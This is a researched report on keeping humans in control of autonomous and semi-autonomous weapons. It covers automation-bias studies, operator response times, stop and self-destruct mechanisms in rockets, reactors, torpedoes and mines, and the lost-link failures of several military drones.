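Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always right. Some of the students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, about two-thirds followed it. This is a fairly pure case of the bias because the students, unlike the Tornado's crew, had instruments that showed the correct answer.

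Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Each did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In the test rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to answer, and some or all of the aircraft's features were obscured.

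After answering, participants usually saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing both, and randomised whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23% of the rounds with advice.

Willingness to change an answer on an algorithm's advice rose with a little background in AI and fell again with more. The statistical model gave these probabilities of switching:

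| Measure of background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Confidence also affected how often people switched their answers on an algorithm's advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Describing the algorithm as thoroughly tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points.

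These results support the idea that a short course might leave operators more trusting than no course at all. They are weaker evidence of automation bias, because switching counts people who accepted a good correction along with those who accepted a bad one. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted the participant's answer in about half the rounds, so a 23% switching rate probably means that people gave way in nearly half of their disagreements with it. Participants also answered before seeing any advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the machine's label first. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for junior personnel on a simple identification task. That seems fair for identifying what is on the screen, but less so when the operator believes a missile is about to hit them.

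People also over-trust other people. Participants in the experiment deferred to the well-trained human analyst slightly more than to the equivalent algorithm. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement at the same spot. He authorised them to fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. He thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome, although he opposes letting machines make the decision in ground combat.

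### Acting before harm

Driving research offers the most direct measurements of how long people take to resume control. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car in non-emergency conditions. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

The comparison with drivers is loose, because a munition's operator only has to press a button rather than take the wheel and steer, but has to interpret a camera picture rather than look at the road. The spread in response times probably does carry over. An operator who takes six seconds on average will often take longer, and in a 45-degree dive the example munition allows less than one second extra. A designer therefore needs to know how long the slowest tenth of decisions take, since the average is of little use.

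The Gettysburg shootings show how slow a chain of command can be. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the events from the Navy's investigation. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain, an officer on the carrier group's staff, gave no order to break off, hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard. The second jet escaped because its pilot accelerated and the missile's motor burned out, so the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

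People chose to fire in that case, so it isn't an example of a machine acting too fast for its supervisors to intervene. The investigation judged the captain's decision wrong on the information available to the ship. A Kuwaiti F/A-18 may also have shot down American F-15s in 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, which would be another error by a person who chose to fire. Anyone who wants a human in control has to compare supervised weapons with how people actually perform, and people with faulty identification friend or foe (IFF) systems also shoot down friendly aircraft.

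### One operator and many weapons

Everything so far concerns one decision at a time. Much of the military appeal of autonomy is that one person could run many weapons, and robotics researchers have a simple estimate of how many:

number of machines = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then has to spend on it. If a searching munition can go five minutes unattended and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator could manage 11 of them.

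This estimate assumes that the munitions dive one at a time. Suppose instead that each dives once, at a random moment in its 30 minutes. The operator spends six seconds on each dive, so if a second dive starts within about five seconds of the first, the operator can't assess both in time to pull the second munition out. With five munitions, the chance of this happening at least once is about 5%. With ten it is 22%, and with twenty it is 66%.

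Real dives would cluster more than this, because a swarm that finds a convoy finds many targets at once. If ten munitions dive together, the operator can properly assess only one. The designer could space out the dives, which would warn the enemy, or provide a single command that aborts all ten. An operator who knows that the group abort would cancel nine good attacks to prevent one bad one will hesitate to use it.

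### What interfaces and training can change

Designers can give the operator more time to intervene. If the example munition flew one full circle at a 45-degree bank before each dive, the operator would gain about 32 seconds, a large improvement on six. The Tornado inquiry's view that a delay would probably have led to a correct reclassification suggests that the extra time might also improve the machine's own classification. But a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour would move over 500 metres during the circle, and the enemy would have longer to shoot the munition down. A ship defending itself against a missile does not have 32 seconds to spare.

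Alarms help operators notice problems only if the operators still trust them, and most alarms about rare breaches are false. An alarm that appears only when the munition is about to commit to a dive should at least come when the operator has a decision to make.

The F/A-18 case suggests a simpler measure. The command post could have displayed each battery's mode beside its launcher status, with a warning that making the launchers ready would cause them to fire. The tactical director would then have known what the order would do, although the display would not have revealed that the track was false.

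Overriding the system should also be easy. *Bias in the loop* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Annotation is very different from combat, but the cause is presumably reluctance to do extra work. An operator who must justify every abort in a report has a similar reason to let a doubtful attack continue.

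Refusal drills train operators on cases where the machine is wrong. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training, and instructors taught crews to question the system's classifications. The Defense Science Board wanted training scenarios to include events that crews had not been briefed on. The 1993 experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, since people watched more closely when they had seen the automation's reliability vary. But nobody has shown that drills alone can make a supervisor dependable, and the results in the field were modest. Hawley wrote in 2017 that total training time had not grown much, soldiers still left crew positions before becoming proficient, and similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

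### Judgment before launch

One reply to these concerns is that people should exercise judgment before activating a weapon rather than while it is operating. People are good at studying an area, weighing the risk to civilians, choosing limits and deciding whether to activate a weapon at all, and they can do this without a ten-second deadline. Horowitz makes this kind of argument about air-to-air missiles, which nobody can recall after launch.

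The Tornado inquiry supports much of the reply. Planners could have narrowed the classification criteria to the missiles Iraq had, loaded the missing IFF codes, or routed returning aircraft away from the Patriot batteries. Any of these might have saved the Tornado more reliably than a more alert crew. But the planners were people too, and they got it wrong despite having weeks to think. A plan that depends on every aircraft's IFF working needs someone to catch a failure. Human judgment during planning reduces the number of errors that reach the supervisor, but nothing in the Patriot record suggests that it eliminates them.

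Another reply is that slow supervision can kill people. In a saturation attack, the enemy fires more missiles at once than a crew can assess. Suppose 20 missiles appear together and the crew has 60 seconds to launch interceptors. An operator who takes six seconds to approve each shot can approve only ten, so the other ten missiles arrive unopposed. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need the Patriot's largely automatic design, and Hawley agrees that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed.

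This is a strong objection to requiring consent for every shot, but a much weaker one to a power to veto. In automatic mode, the Patriot fires without waiting for the operator, so only a mistaken veto lets a missile through. However, the evidence on noticing and doubting suggests that supervision by veto will be nominal under such pressure.

How much it matters whether a supervisor can intervene in time depends on what else is in the sky. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a mistaken target was unlikely and the consequences of hesitating were enormous. The Army then used similar logic in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board expected missiles and aircraft to arrive together in future wars, and still recommended more operator control.

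After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. The rule was never tested, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots needed to stop.

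## Stop mechanisms in other safety-critical systems

The Patriot soldiers who shot down the F/A-18 had a working abort command but did not use it. Engineers in other fields have built stops that rely less on an alert person. Test ranges destroy rockets that stray, factories cut the power to dangerous machines, and some torpedoes shut themselves off if they turn back towards the ship that fired them. Land mines are in some ways most like the example munition, because they also attack whatever sets off their sensors without anyone confirming the target.

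### Flight termination on test ranges

A flight termination system is separate equipment that ends the flight of a rocket, missile or drone that has become dangerous. American test ranges follow the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), usually called RCC 319. On a large rocket, the system typically has its own radio receivers, batteries and explosive charge, with a safety device that prevents the charge from firing until someone arms it.

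A safety officer on the ground tracks the rocket. If it heads for a protected area, the officer sends an arm command and then a terminate command. The receiver ignores the terminate command unless the arm command has arrived, so one stray signal is less likely to destroy a healthy rocket. The command goes from the receiver to the arming device without passing through the flight computer. An explosive charge then breaks open the motor or the fuel tanks, thrust ends, and the debris falls. Nobody can reverse a termination once it starts. For aircraft, the standard notes that it may be better to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft can no longer glide.

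The system must have a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. Proving that by trial alone would take about 3,000 terminations without a failure, so the standard relies on design rules, component tests and preflight checks. With a few exceptions, such as antennas, no single failure may disable the system. Each of its two halves has its own power source, cables and connectors, and engineers mount the duplicate parts as far apart as they can, sometimes on opposite sides of the rocket. The failure of any other system on board must not disable this one either.

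The standard also separates the range safety staff, who operate the termination consoles, from the team testing the rocket, which may not activate the system without the staff's approval. The people who most want the flight to continue therefore do not decide when to end it. A military unit that launches a munition usually has no comparable outside group monitoring the launch.

One rule, which would apply almost directly to the example munition, requires a drone with an autopilot to have a termination path independent of its ordinary command link. The ordinary link can serve as a second path, but it must not be able to override or disable the independent one. The example munition has one data link, which carries both the pictures the operator watches and the command to stop, so a single fault could remove both. However, range staff can waive some of the duplication on small vehicles that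 have no room for it.

Space launch ranges are replacing the safety officer's command with software on the rocket. The software compares the rocket's position and speed with limits that engineers loaded before launch. It ends the flight if the rocket exceeds those limits, behaves erratically or starts to break up. RCC 319 requires at least two independent sources of tracking data, so that the decision does not depend on a single faulty sensor.

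SpaceX first launched a Falcon 9 with automatic termination in February 2017. General Jay Raymond, then head of Air Force Space Command, said it would save time and money because launches would need fewer radars, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) says the software is progressively replacing ground staff and equipment, although NASA adds its own requirements for crewed launches. Defense Daily reports that the main American launch ranges will support human-commanded destruction for existing test programmes only until 1 October 2030. After that, programmes that still need it will have to provide their own systems.

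Automatic termination on rockets is good evidence that safety authorities will trust a machine to stop another machine without asking a person. But the decision to stop is based on position and motion, which sensors can measure well. The equivalent for the example munition is a rule that ends the flight at the edge of the five-kilometre square, but rocket termination is no guide to recognising a farm lorry.

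### What a second channel is worth

Duplicating a stop mechanism helps a great deal if the two copies fail for unrelated reasons. If each copy independently fails 1 time in 100, both fail 1 time in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100).

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flat shared battery. These shared failures happen 1 time in 1,000. The remaining failures, 9 in 1,000 for each channel, are independent and coincide about 8 times in 100,000. Adding the two gives about 108 in 100,000, or roughly 1 in 900. In general, if each channel fails with probability *p*, and a share *β* (beta) of those failures is common to both, the probability that both fail is

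*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

| Share of failures common to both channels | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 900 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |

If the two channels shared a tenth of their failures, the pair would narrowly miss the 0.999 reliability that RCC 319 requires. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would reduce the chance of failure only from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,000. Engineers would do better to find and remove the shared cause, which is why the standard covers separate batteries and mounting positions in such detail.

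Two computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake at the same moment. For automatic termination, the Range Commanders Council requires that redundant systems share no credible software failure. It suggests adding a simple independent circuit that ends the flight if the processors stop working normally. This circuit would catch a crashed computer, but not a program that runs normally with the wrong boundary.

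The same arithmetic applies when an operator and an onboard monitor both depend on one satellite receiver. The share of common failures is hard to estimate in advance, and the 10% used here is only an illustration.

### Emergency stops and reactor shutdown

Pressing the emergency stop button on a factory machine usually breaks a circuit. While the machine runs, a small current through the button's closed contacts holds a relay shut, which lets power reach the motor. When that current stops, the relay opens and the motor loses power. A cut wire or a failed supply also stops the current, so the most likely faults shut the machine down instead of disabling the button.

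An emergency stop circuit is separate from the software that normally runs the machine, so a crashed controller can't block it. The stop button stays down until someone releases it by hand, and releasing it does not restart the machine. Relays in the circuit can still fail dangerously if their contacts weld together, so designers often put two in series and have the circuit check that both have opened before it allows a restart.

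In a typical pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. To shut the reactor down, the protection system cuts the current, and the rods fall in under gravity and absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. A power failure also makes the rods fall. Several sets of sensors measure each important quantity. The system may shut the reactor down only when, for example, two out of four sets detect a problem, so one faulty sensor can neither force a shutdown nor prevent one.

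American design rules treat these properties as separate requirements. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety* lists one criterion for the protection system's independence, another for how it fails, and a third for its separation from ordinary control. A further rule requires the safety systems to work even when a component fails. Lecture slides from a university Department of Nuclear Science and Engineering explain that this single-failure rule aims at high reliability without putting a number on it, and that looking for the worst single failure also helps engineers understand the system. RCC 319 both sets a numerical reliability target and bans single points of failure.

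Unlike the factory button, a rocket's termination charge needs power to work. If the battery dies, the rocket flies on with no way to destroy it. Some termination receivers therefore fire the charge when the voltage stays below a set level for 10 to 20 milliseconds, while there is still enough power to do so. However, a brief electrical fault could then destroy a working rocket. To reduce that risk, engineers can connect two receivers so that neither reacts to a power loss unless both detect one. A command from the ground still works through either receiver.

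Stopping a nuclear reactor does not by itself make it safe. Just after shutdown, radioactive decay still produces around 6% of the heat the reactor made at full power. At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically, as designed, when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and three cores melted.

On a flying munition, the factory principle suits the warhead better than the engine. A designer could make the fuze depend on power from a separate safety unit, so that the warhead cannot fire if the unit fails or cuts the power. The munition might still hit a lorry at 50 metres a second and leave unexploded material in the road, but that would be much less harmful than a detonation.

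### Torpedoes that turn back

On 24 October 1944 the submarine USS Tang fired her last torpedo at a damaged Japanese transport in the Formosa Strait. The torpedo immediately curved sharply to the left and began to circle back. The crew saw the fault almost at once and went to emergency speed to try to swing clear, but the torpedo struck near the stern about 20 seconds after firing. The explosion sank the Tang, and nine of the 87 men on board survived.

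The U.S. Navy's war damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, describes two safeguards that failed to prevent the sinking. The crew had spent about an hour checking their last two torpedoes and had found the steering mechanism moving freely. The torpedo also had a delay that kept its warhead from arming until it had run about 200 yards, to protect the submarine from an explosion just outside the tube. The delay lasted only about 12 seconds, and the torpedo took longer than that to circle back. The report adds that another submarine, the Tullibee, had probably sunk in the same way in March of that year.

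Unlike the Patriot crews, the Tang's crew knew within moments that the weapon had gone wrong, but they had no way to stop it.

The Navy was already developing a device to prevent circular runs when it wrote the report. A later version appears in *MIL-G-19027D(OS)*, a military specification for the steering gyroscope of the Mk 37 torpedo. The gyroscope's spinning rotor keeps pointing the same way while the torpedo turns around it, so the angle between them shows how far the torpedo has turned. Once the torpedo has turned 165 to 175 degrees from its firing course in either direction, a pair of contacts closes and shuts it off.

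A similar device might well have saved the Tang. If her torpedo turned at a steady rate and completed a full circle in 20 seconds, it would have passed 170 degrees after nine or ten seconds, before its warhead armed.

This design is attractive because it needs no operator or radio link and does not have to recognise a friendly submarine. It measures an angle that a torpedo should not need to reach on the way to its target. But the contacts sit inside the same gyroscope that steers the torpedo. They should detect a jammed rudder, because the gyroscope still registers the turn. If the gyroscope itself fails and its rotor swings round with the torpedo, it registers no turn and the contacts stay open, so one fault disables both the steering and the stop.

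The device also works only on the way to the target. When the torpedo "enables", or starts searching, an electrical signal withdraws the contacts so that the torpedo can turn freely during its attack. Otherwise, the device would shut off a homing torpedo that had to circle to find a submarine.

Designers of homing torpedoes used other limits during the hunting phase. According to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*, some air-launched torpedoes had a switch that disabled homing above a set depth, such as 40 feet. This protected friendly ships on the surface, but an enemy submarine could escape by staying near the surface. Torpedoes that submarines fired at escort ships had a switch that disabled homing below a set depth instead. Some torpedoes also ran straight until they were near the target before they began to home. These limits relied on depth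 and distance because the torpedoes could not identify their targets.

When no such measurement was enough, the Navy limited where it used the weapon. Time's *Deep Hunting* explains that the Mark 46 torpedo could not tell a friendly submarine from a hostile one, and that the Navy therefore planned to fire it only in waters where none of its own submarines were operating. Those waters are an authorised domain in the sense used for the example munition, and the restriction depends on the Navy knowing where its submarines are. A commander on land can rarely be as sure that an area is free of civilians.

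### Mines that switch themselves off

A mine should stop being dangerous once it no longer serves a military purpose, but it usually has no operator to switch it off. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the convention under which states are discussing autonomous weapons, requires anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or rockets to have a mechanism that destroys the mine. They must also have a backup, called self-deactivation, which makes the mine inoperable once an essential component, such as its battery, is permanently exhausted.

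The protocol sets two limits:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- No more than 1 in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days, once the backup has had time to work.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, the rules allow up to 1,000 to remain intact after a month and up to ten to remain active after four months. If 1,000 survive the first mechanism, the backup must disable at least 990 of them.

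The battery is a good backup for the same reason that the factory button is a good design. If the battery of an electrically fired mine dies early, the self-destruct mechanism may not work, but the mine won't work either. A fault that disables the first mechanism can therefore trigger the second, which makes the battery a much better backup than a second copy of the same timer.

The limits also cover hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside marked, guarded areas. But for anti-vehicle mines that aircraft or artillery deliver, the protocol requires self-destruction or neutralisation and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no failure rate. States could also delay compliance for older anti-personnel mines by up to nine years.

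American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, an unusually large field test of such a mechanism. The Department of Defense put the mechanism's reliability at 99.99%. It had tested almost 67,000 mines on a proving ground over 14 years and found none still live afterwards. At 99.99% reliability, about 12 of the Gulf War mines should have failed to destroy themselves. A contractor clearing one of Kuwait's seven sectors reported finding 1,977 that had failed, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

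The department disputed the contractor's data, with some reason. The contractor listed 746 artillery-delivered anti-tank mines of one family, although the department had recorded firing only 432. Presumably some were misidentified, or the firing records were incomplete. But the result does not depend on those mines. The contractor also reported finding 1,046 intact Gator mines, a mixture of anti-tank and anti-personnel types dropped by aircraft. Those mines, from a single sector, were 0.9% of the 116,770 Gators used in the war, about 90 times the rate the department claimed. The department's own mine project manager had visited the clearance work and thought its records thorough and accurate.

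An Army field manual from 1998 gives a failure rate of 2 to 5%, which fits the Kuwaiti count far better than 99.99% reliability does. The protocol allows up to 10% of mines to fail to self-destruct, so the count does not show that these mines would have broken the treaty. It also does not show how many could still work as mines, since flat batteries may have disabled most of them and some may never have armed. The contractor's staff still treated them as hazardous, and believed that a few had exploded with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war.

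Ground conditions may explain part of the gap. Army manuals warn that these mines are less reliable on sand, slopes, snow, vegetation and hard surfaces, and a proving ground does not reproduce every battlefield. The department also told the GAO that all American mines since 1970 had used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design. A shared design makes testing simpler, but a weakness in it could affect every type at once.

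To allow for the uncertainty, bomb disposal teams waited 22 days before approaching a mine with a maximum setting of 15 days, and then normally blew it up from a distance. People living nearby may not know about that precaution.

Images from Iran in March 2026 appeared to show American Gator mines, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* (2026) says that crews can set the anti-tank version to self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, but that the mechanism does not always work. In April, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked the Pentagon whether it had used the mines and what precautions it took against failures.

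For the example munition, a timer is probably the easiest of these mechanisms to copy. Every flight reaches the end of its authorised time, so the timer does not have to detect a rare mistake. But the Gulf War figures suggest that a manufacturer's failure rate from a test site may not hold in a town.

### What a fielded weapon lacks

Stop mechanisms on rockets, factory machines and reactors benefit from three conditions: the designers know of a safe state, nobody hostile is nearby, and normal operation seldom calls for a stop. Torpedoes, mines and loitering munitions meet only some of these conditions.

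| System | Safe state | Friendly setting | Stop rarely needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket on a test range | Debris in a cleared area | Yes | Yes |
| Factory machine | Standing still | Yes | Yes |
| Reactor | Shut down and cooled | Yes | Yes |
| Torpedo | Motor off | No | Yes |
| Self-destructing mine | Destroyed or inert | No | No, every mine must stop |
| Loitering munition | Depends on what is below | No | Uncertain in combat |

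Test range staff create much of the safe state before launch by clearing an area and planning the flight so that debris will fall there. An army cannot evacuate the five-kilometre square under the example munition, and if it could, farm lorries would be much less of a concern.

A fielded weapon also lacks the favorable conditions of a test range, where staff assign the radio frequency for the stop command and arrange for a signal about 16 times as strong as the receiver needs. They can test the equipment shortly before launch, and nobody nearby gains from blocking or faking the command. Makers usually fit termination systems to missiles for test flights but not to those used in combat. Deployed American nuclear missiles have no destruct command either, partly for fear that an enemy could learn to send it.

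How often a munition would need to be stopped depends on its software and where it is used, and nobody has published reliable rates from combat. In combat, a false stop can also lead to deaths, whereas a range that destroys a working rocket loses only an expensive test. Soldiers may disable a mechanism that has stopped valid attacks, as F-16 pilots might switch off Auto GCAS after a false pull-up.

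Even with better hardware, the example munition would differ from a reactor or a rocket in another way. A reactor normally runs well below its shutdown temperature, and a rocket on course stays well away from nearby towns, so engineers can set the limit between normal operation and danger. The munition has no such gap, because its worst mistake, attacking the wrong vehicle, involves the same dive and explosion as a correct attack. A stop triggered by speed, height or closing distance would therefore cancel every attack, including the lawful ones. To cancel only the wrong ones, it would have to identify what the munition was about to hit.

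## What the weapon does when it loses contact

The example munition has a single data link, and its operator can call off a mistaken attack only while that link works. Jamming, a hill or a broken radio could cut the link at any point in the 30-minute flight. An uncrewed aircraft's response to losing its link is called its lost-link behaviour, and people have to choose it before launch.

The uplink carries commands to the munition, and the downlink carries pictures and status reports back. If only the uplink fails, the operator can watch the munition dive on a farm lorry but cannot stop it. If only the downlink fails, an abort command would still work, but the operator cannot see when one is needed.

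Lost-link behaviour generally starts when the aircraft stops receiving its uplink, but radio signals often fade for a moment, so the software has to wait before it treats silence as a lost link. Suppose a munition in a ten-second, 45-degree dive waits five seconds, takes one more second to react, and needs 1.1 seconds to pull out. It could then break off the dive only if the link failed in the first 2.9 seconds. A one-second wait would extend that to 6.9 seconds, but brief fades would then cancel more good attacks.

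### Possible behaviours

| Behaviour | What it protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a set point | The aircraft, and people near the target | A live warhead flying over friendly troops, perhaps on an outdated route |
| Loiter until contact returns | The chance to finish the mission under supervision | Enemy fire, or an empty fuel tank |
| Abort the current attack | Whoever is under the dive | A valid target escapes |
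| Self-destruct | People elsewhere, and secret equipment | Falling debris, and the loss of a working weapon |
| Continue against a target already chosen | An attack that a person has approved | The situation changes, or the tracker follows the wrong object |
| Go on selecting targets | The whole mission | Any later mistake, with nobody able to stop it |

Designers can combine several responses to a lost link. A munition might abort its dive, circle for two minutes in case the link comes back, and then fly to empty ground and destroy itself.

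According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600 could lose their data link and still pursue a target that the operator had already selected. A human still chooses the target, but nobody can cancel the attack once the link is lost, even if a school bus pulls up beside the target.

A weapon that keeps selecting targets after it loses contact has no supervisor for the rest of its flight. Just Security cites a 2021 UN report on the possible use of such a weapon in Libya. Government forces there used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, to find and attack supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this. The HALO Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would revive and extend the rule on lost communications that was removed from the American directive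 in 2023.

An aircraft that loses contact may not follow the behaviour chosen for it. In a NASA paper on drones in American civil airspace, Fern et al. noted that lost-link procedures varied substantially between aircraft and missions, that no common standard covered them, and that aircraft did not always follow them as their crews expected. Three American drones show how far an aircraft can travel when this happens.

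### The Reaper that headed for Tajikistan

On 13 September 2009, controllers in the United States lost contact with an armed MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone flew towards the border with Tajikistan, and repeated attempts to regain control failed. The Air Force sent an F-15E fighter, which disabled the drone's engine with a Sidewinder missile. The controller regained control at the last minute and steered the Reaper into a remote mountainside, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which relays a newspaper report based on leaked Pentagon documents.

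The first official account, the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, says that a manned aircraft "took proactive measures" but does not mention the controller's late recovery. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* reports that this was the first time a pilot had to shoot down an errant drone. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that the order came only after controllers had exhausted every other option.

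A Reaper that loses its uplink should fly its "emergency mission", a stored route that keeps its movements predictable until a crew can recover it. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* describes this procedure in its account of a 2017 crash. The 2009 aircraft presumably had a similar route. Either it did not follow the route, or the route led towards the border.

The Air Force does not appear to have published the cause. *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* (Harwood, 2009) reports that an Air Force spokesman said that week that the service did not know how or why the operators had lost control. Drone Wars UK's *Drone crash database* lists the crash as a lost link and cites only a press report, although it cites Air Force investigations for many other crashes. If the controller did regain control, the drone could still respond to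 commands, which suggests a fault in the link or the stored route rather than in the flight controls, but this inference is based on one sentence in a secondhand account.

Investigators did explain two later failures of the emergency mission. In the 2017 crash, a distant crew flying a Reaper by satellite handed it over to a local crew for landing. The local pilot had to send the aircraft a new emergency mission. He thought he had done so, and a confirmation message had appeared on his display, but the aircraft never received it. He also switched off the aircraft's satellite modem before landing, a common practice that freed the distant crew for other work.

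During the aircraft's final approach, another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power and drowned out the downlink. The local crew could no longer see what their aircraft was doing. About a minute later they deliberately cut the uplink, as their emergency procedures required, to make the aircraft fly its emergency mission. It followed the distant crew's old route, away from the airfield. That route contained waypoints that nobody had deleted, and the aircraft did not have enough fuel to fly through them all and return. It crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the loss of the downlink. Neither crew could regain contact with it, partly because only a command over the uplink could have switched the satellite modem back on.

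The Reaper's lost-link behaviour worked as designed in 2017, but it used the wrong data. Similarly, a munition with an outdated return point could fly to a position that friendly troops had left an hour earlier.

The other accident involved an MQ-1B Predator, a smaller armed drone, in January 2016. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) traces it to a memory failure in the flight computer. The computer reset itself, which most likely cut the command link. The same fault had probably already corrupted the emergency mission, so the Predator flew towards a false waypoint and altitude and descended gradually into the ground. This was a common-cause failure, in which a single fault removed the human override and damaged the plan meant to replace it. Range engineers try to prevent such failures in flight termination systems.

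### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing more than a tonne, at Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after takeoff, its operators lost contact. The Fire Scout's software should have brought it straight back to the airfield to land, a Navy spokesman explained in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead it flew 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. It came within about 40 miles of Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The operators regained control after switching to another ground control station.

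The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedures (FlightGlobal, 2010). The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that the error combined with an unfortunate action by a user, but neither source identifies the action or explains the software fault in detail. The Navy restricted flights and wrote a software modification.

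The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. Those hours are modest evidence about its ordinary flying and weaker evidence about its lost-link software, which flies the aircraft only when contact fails. Testers therefore have to cut the link on purpose, in many phases of flight, and count those trials separately from total flying hours.

A second ground station saved this aircraft. The operators of a munition already in its dive would not have had time to move to one.

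### The Shadow that reached Colorado

The US Army's RQ-7 Shadow is a reconnaissance drone with a 20-foot wingspan. On 31 January 2017, soldiers launched one at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona and lost contact soon afterwards. The Army searched nearby, found nothing, and announced that the aircraft had probably disintegrated. But it had flown about 630 miles, and a hiker later found it in a tree west of Denver, missing a wing.

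The Shadow's software can send it back to its launch point when the link fails. *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US*, by Stars and Stripes, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who thought the emergency programming might have failed and the aircraft had perhaps "just kept flying on the heading in whichever direction it was pointed last". The radar track does not entirely fit this explanation, because it shows the Shadow flying east, turning sharply through 90 degrees after crossing into New Mexico, and then heading north. Something on board, or a fault in the flight controls, must have turned it after the loss of contact. The Army was still investigating when the article appeared, so the article does not explain why the Shadow failed to return.

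The Shadow's published range of 77 miles is the reach of its ground station's radio, not the distance the aircraft could fly. It could stay up for nine hours, and it covered the first 400 miles in about five hours and ten minutes. At the same speed, the other 232 miles would have taken three more hours, so it had enough fuel to reach Colorado even without the strong southwesterly winds that day.

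An independent timer would have limited the Shadow's flight no matter what had gone wrong with its navigation. A timer would also limit the example munition's flight, provided it is separate from the autopilot, so that the fault that cut the link cannot also stop the timer.

None of these drones chose its own targets, so the main danger to people from their faults was a crash. An autonomous munition that kept flying in the same way could also attack anything that matched its target profile.

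### The jamming dilemma

Even a perfectly reliable lost-link behaviour leaves a hard choice when an enemy is causing the loss. The argument has four premises:

1. A person can override a distant weapon only over a link.
2. An enemy can cut the link.
3. If the weapon stops when it loses the link, the enemy gains by jamming it.
4. If the weapon continues, nobody can override it.

If all four are true, a force under jamming has to give up either the attack or the override.

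An operator needs a link to send a weapon a command, but cutting the link can also act as a command. The crew of the 2017 Reaper cut their own uplink to start the emergency mission. Similarly, the operator of a munition that stops when it loses contact can stop it by switching off the transmitter. Jamming cannot prevent this because it also breaks the link, which means the enemy can stop the munition too. The operator cannot use this method to redirect the munition, for example to a different road.

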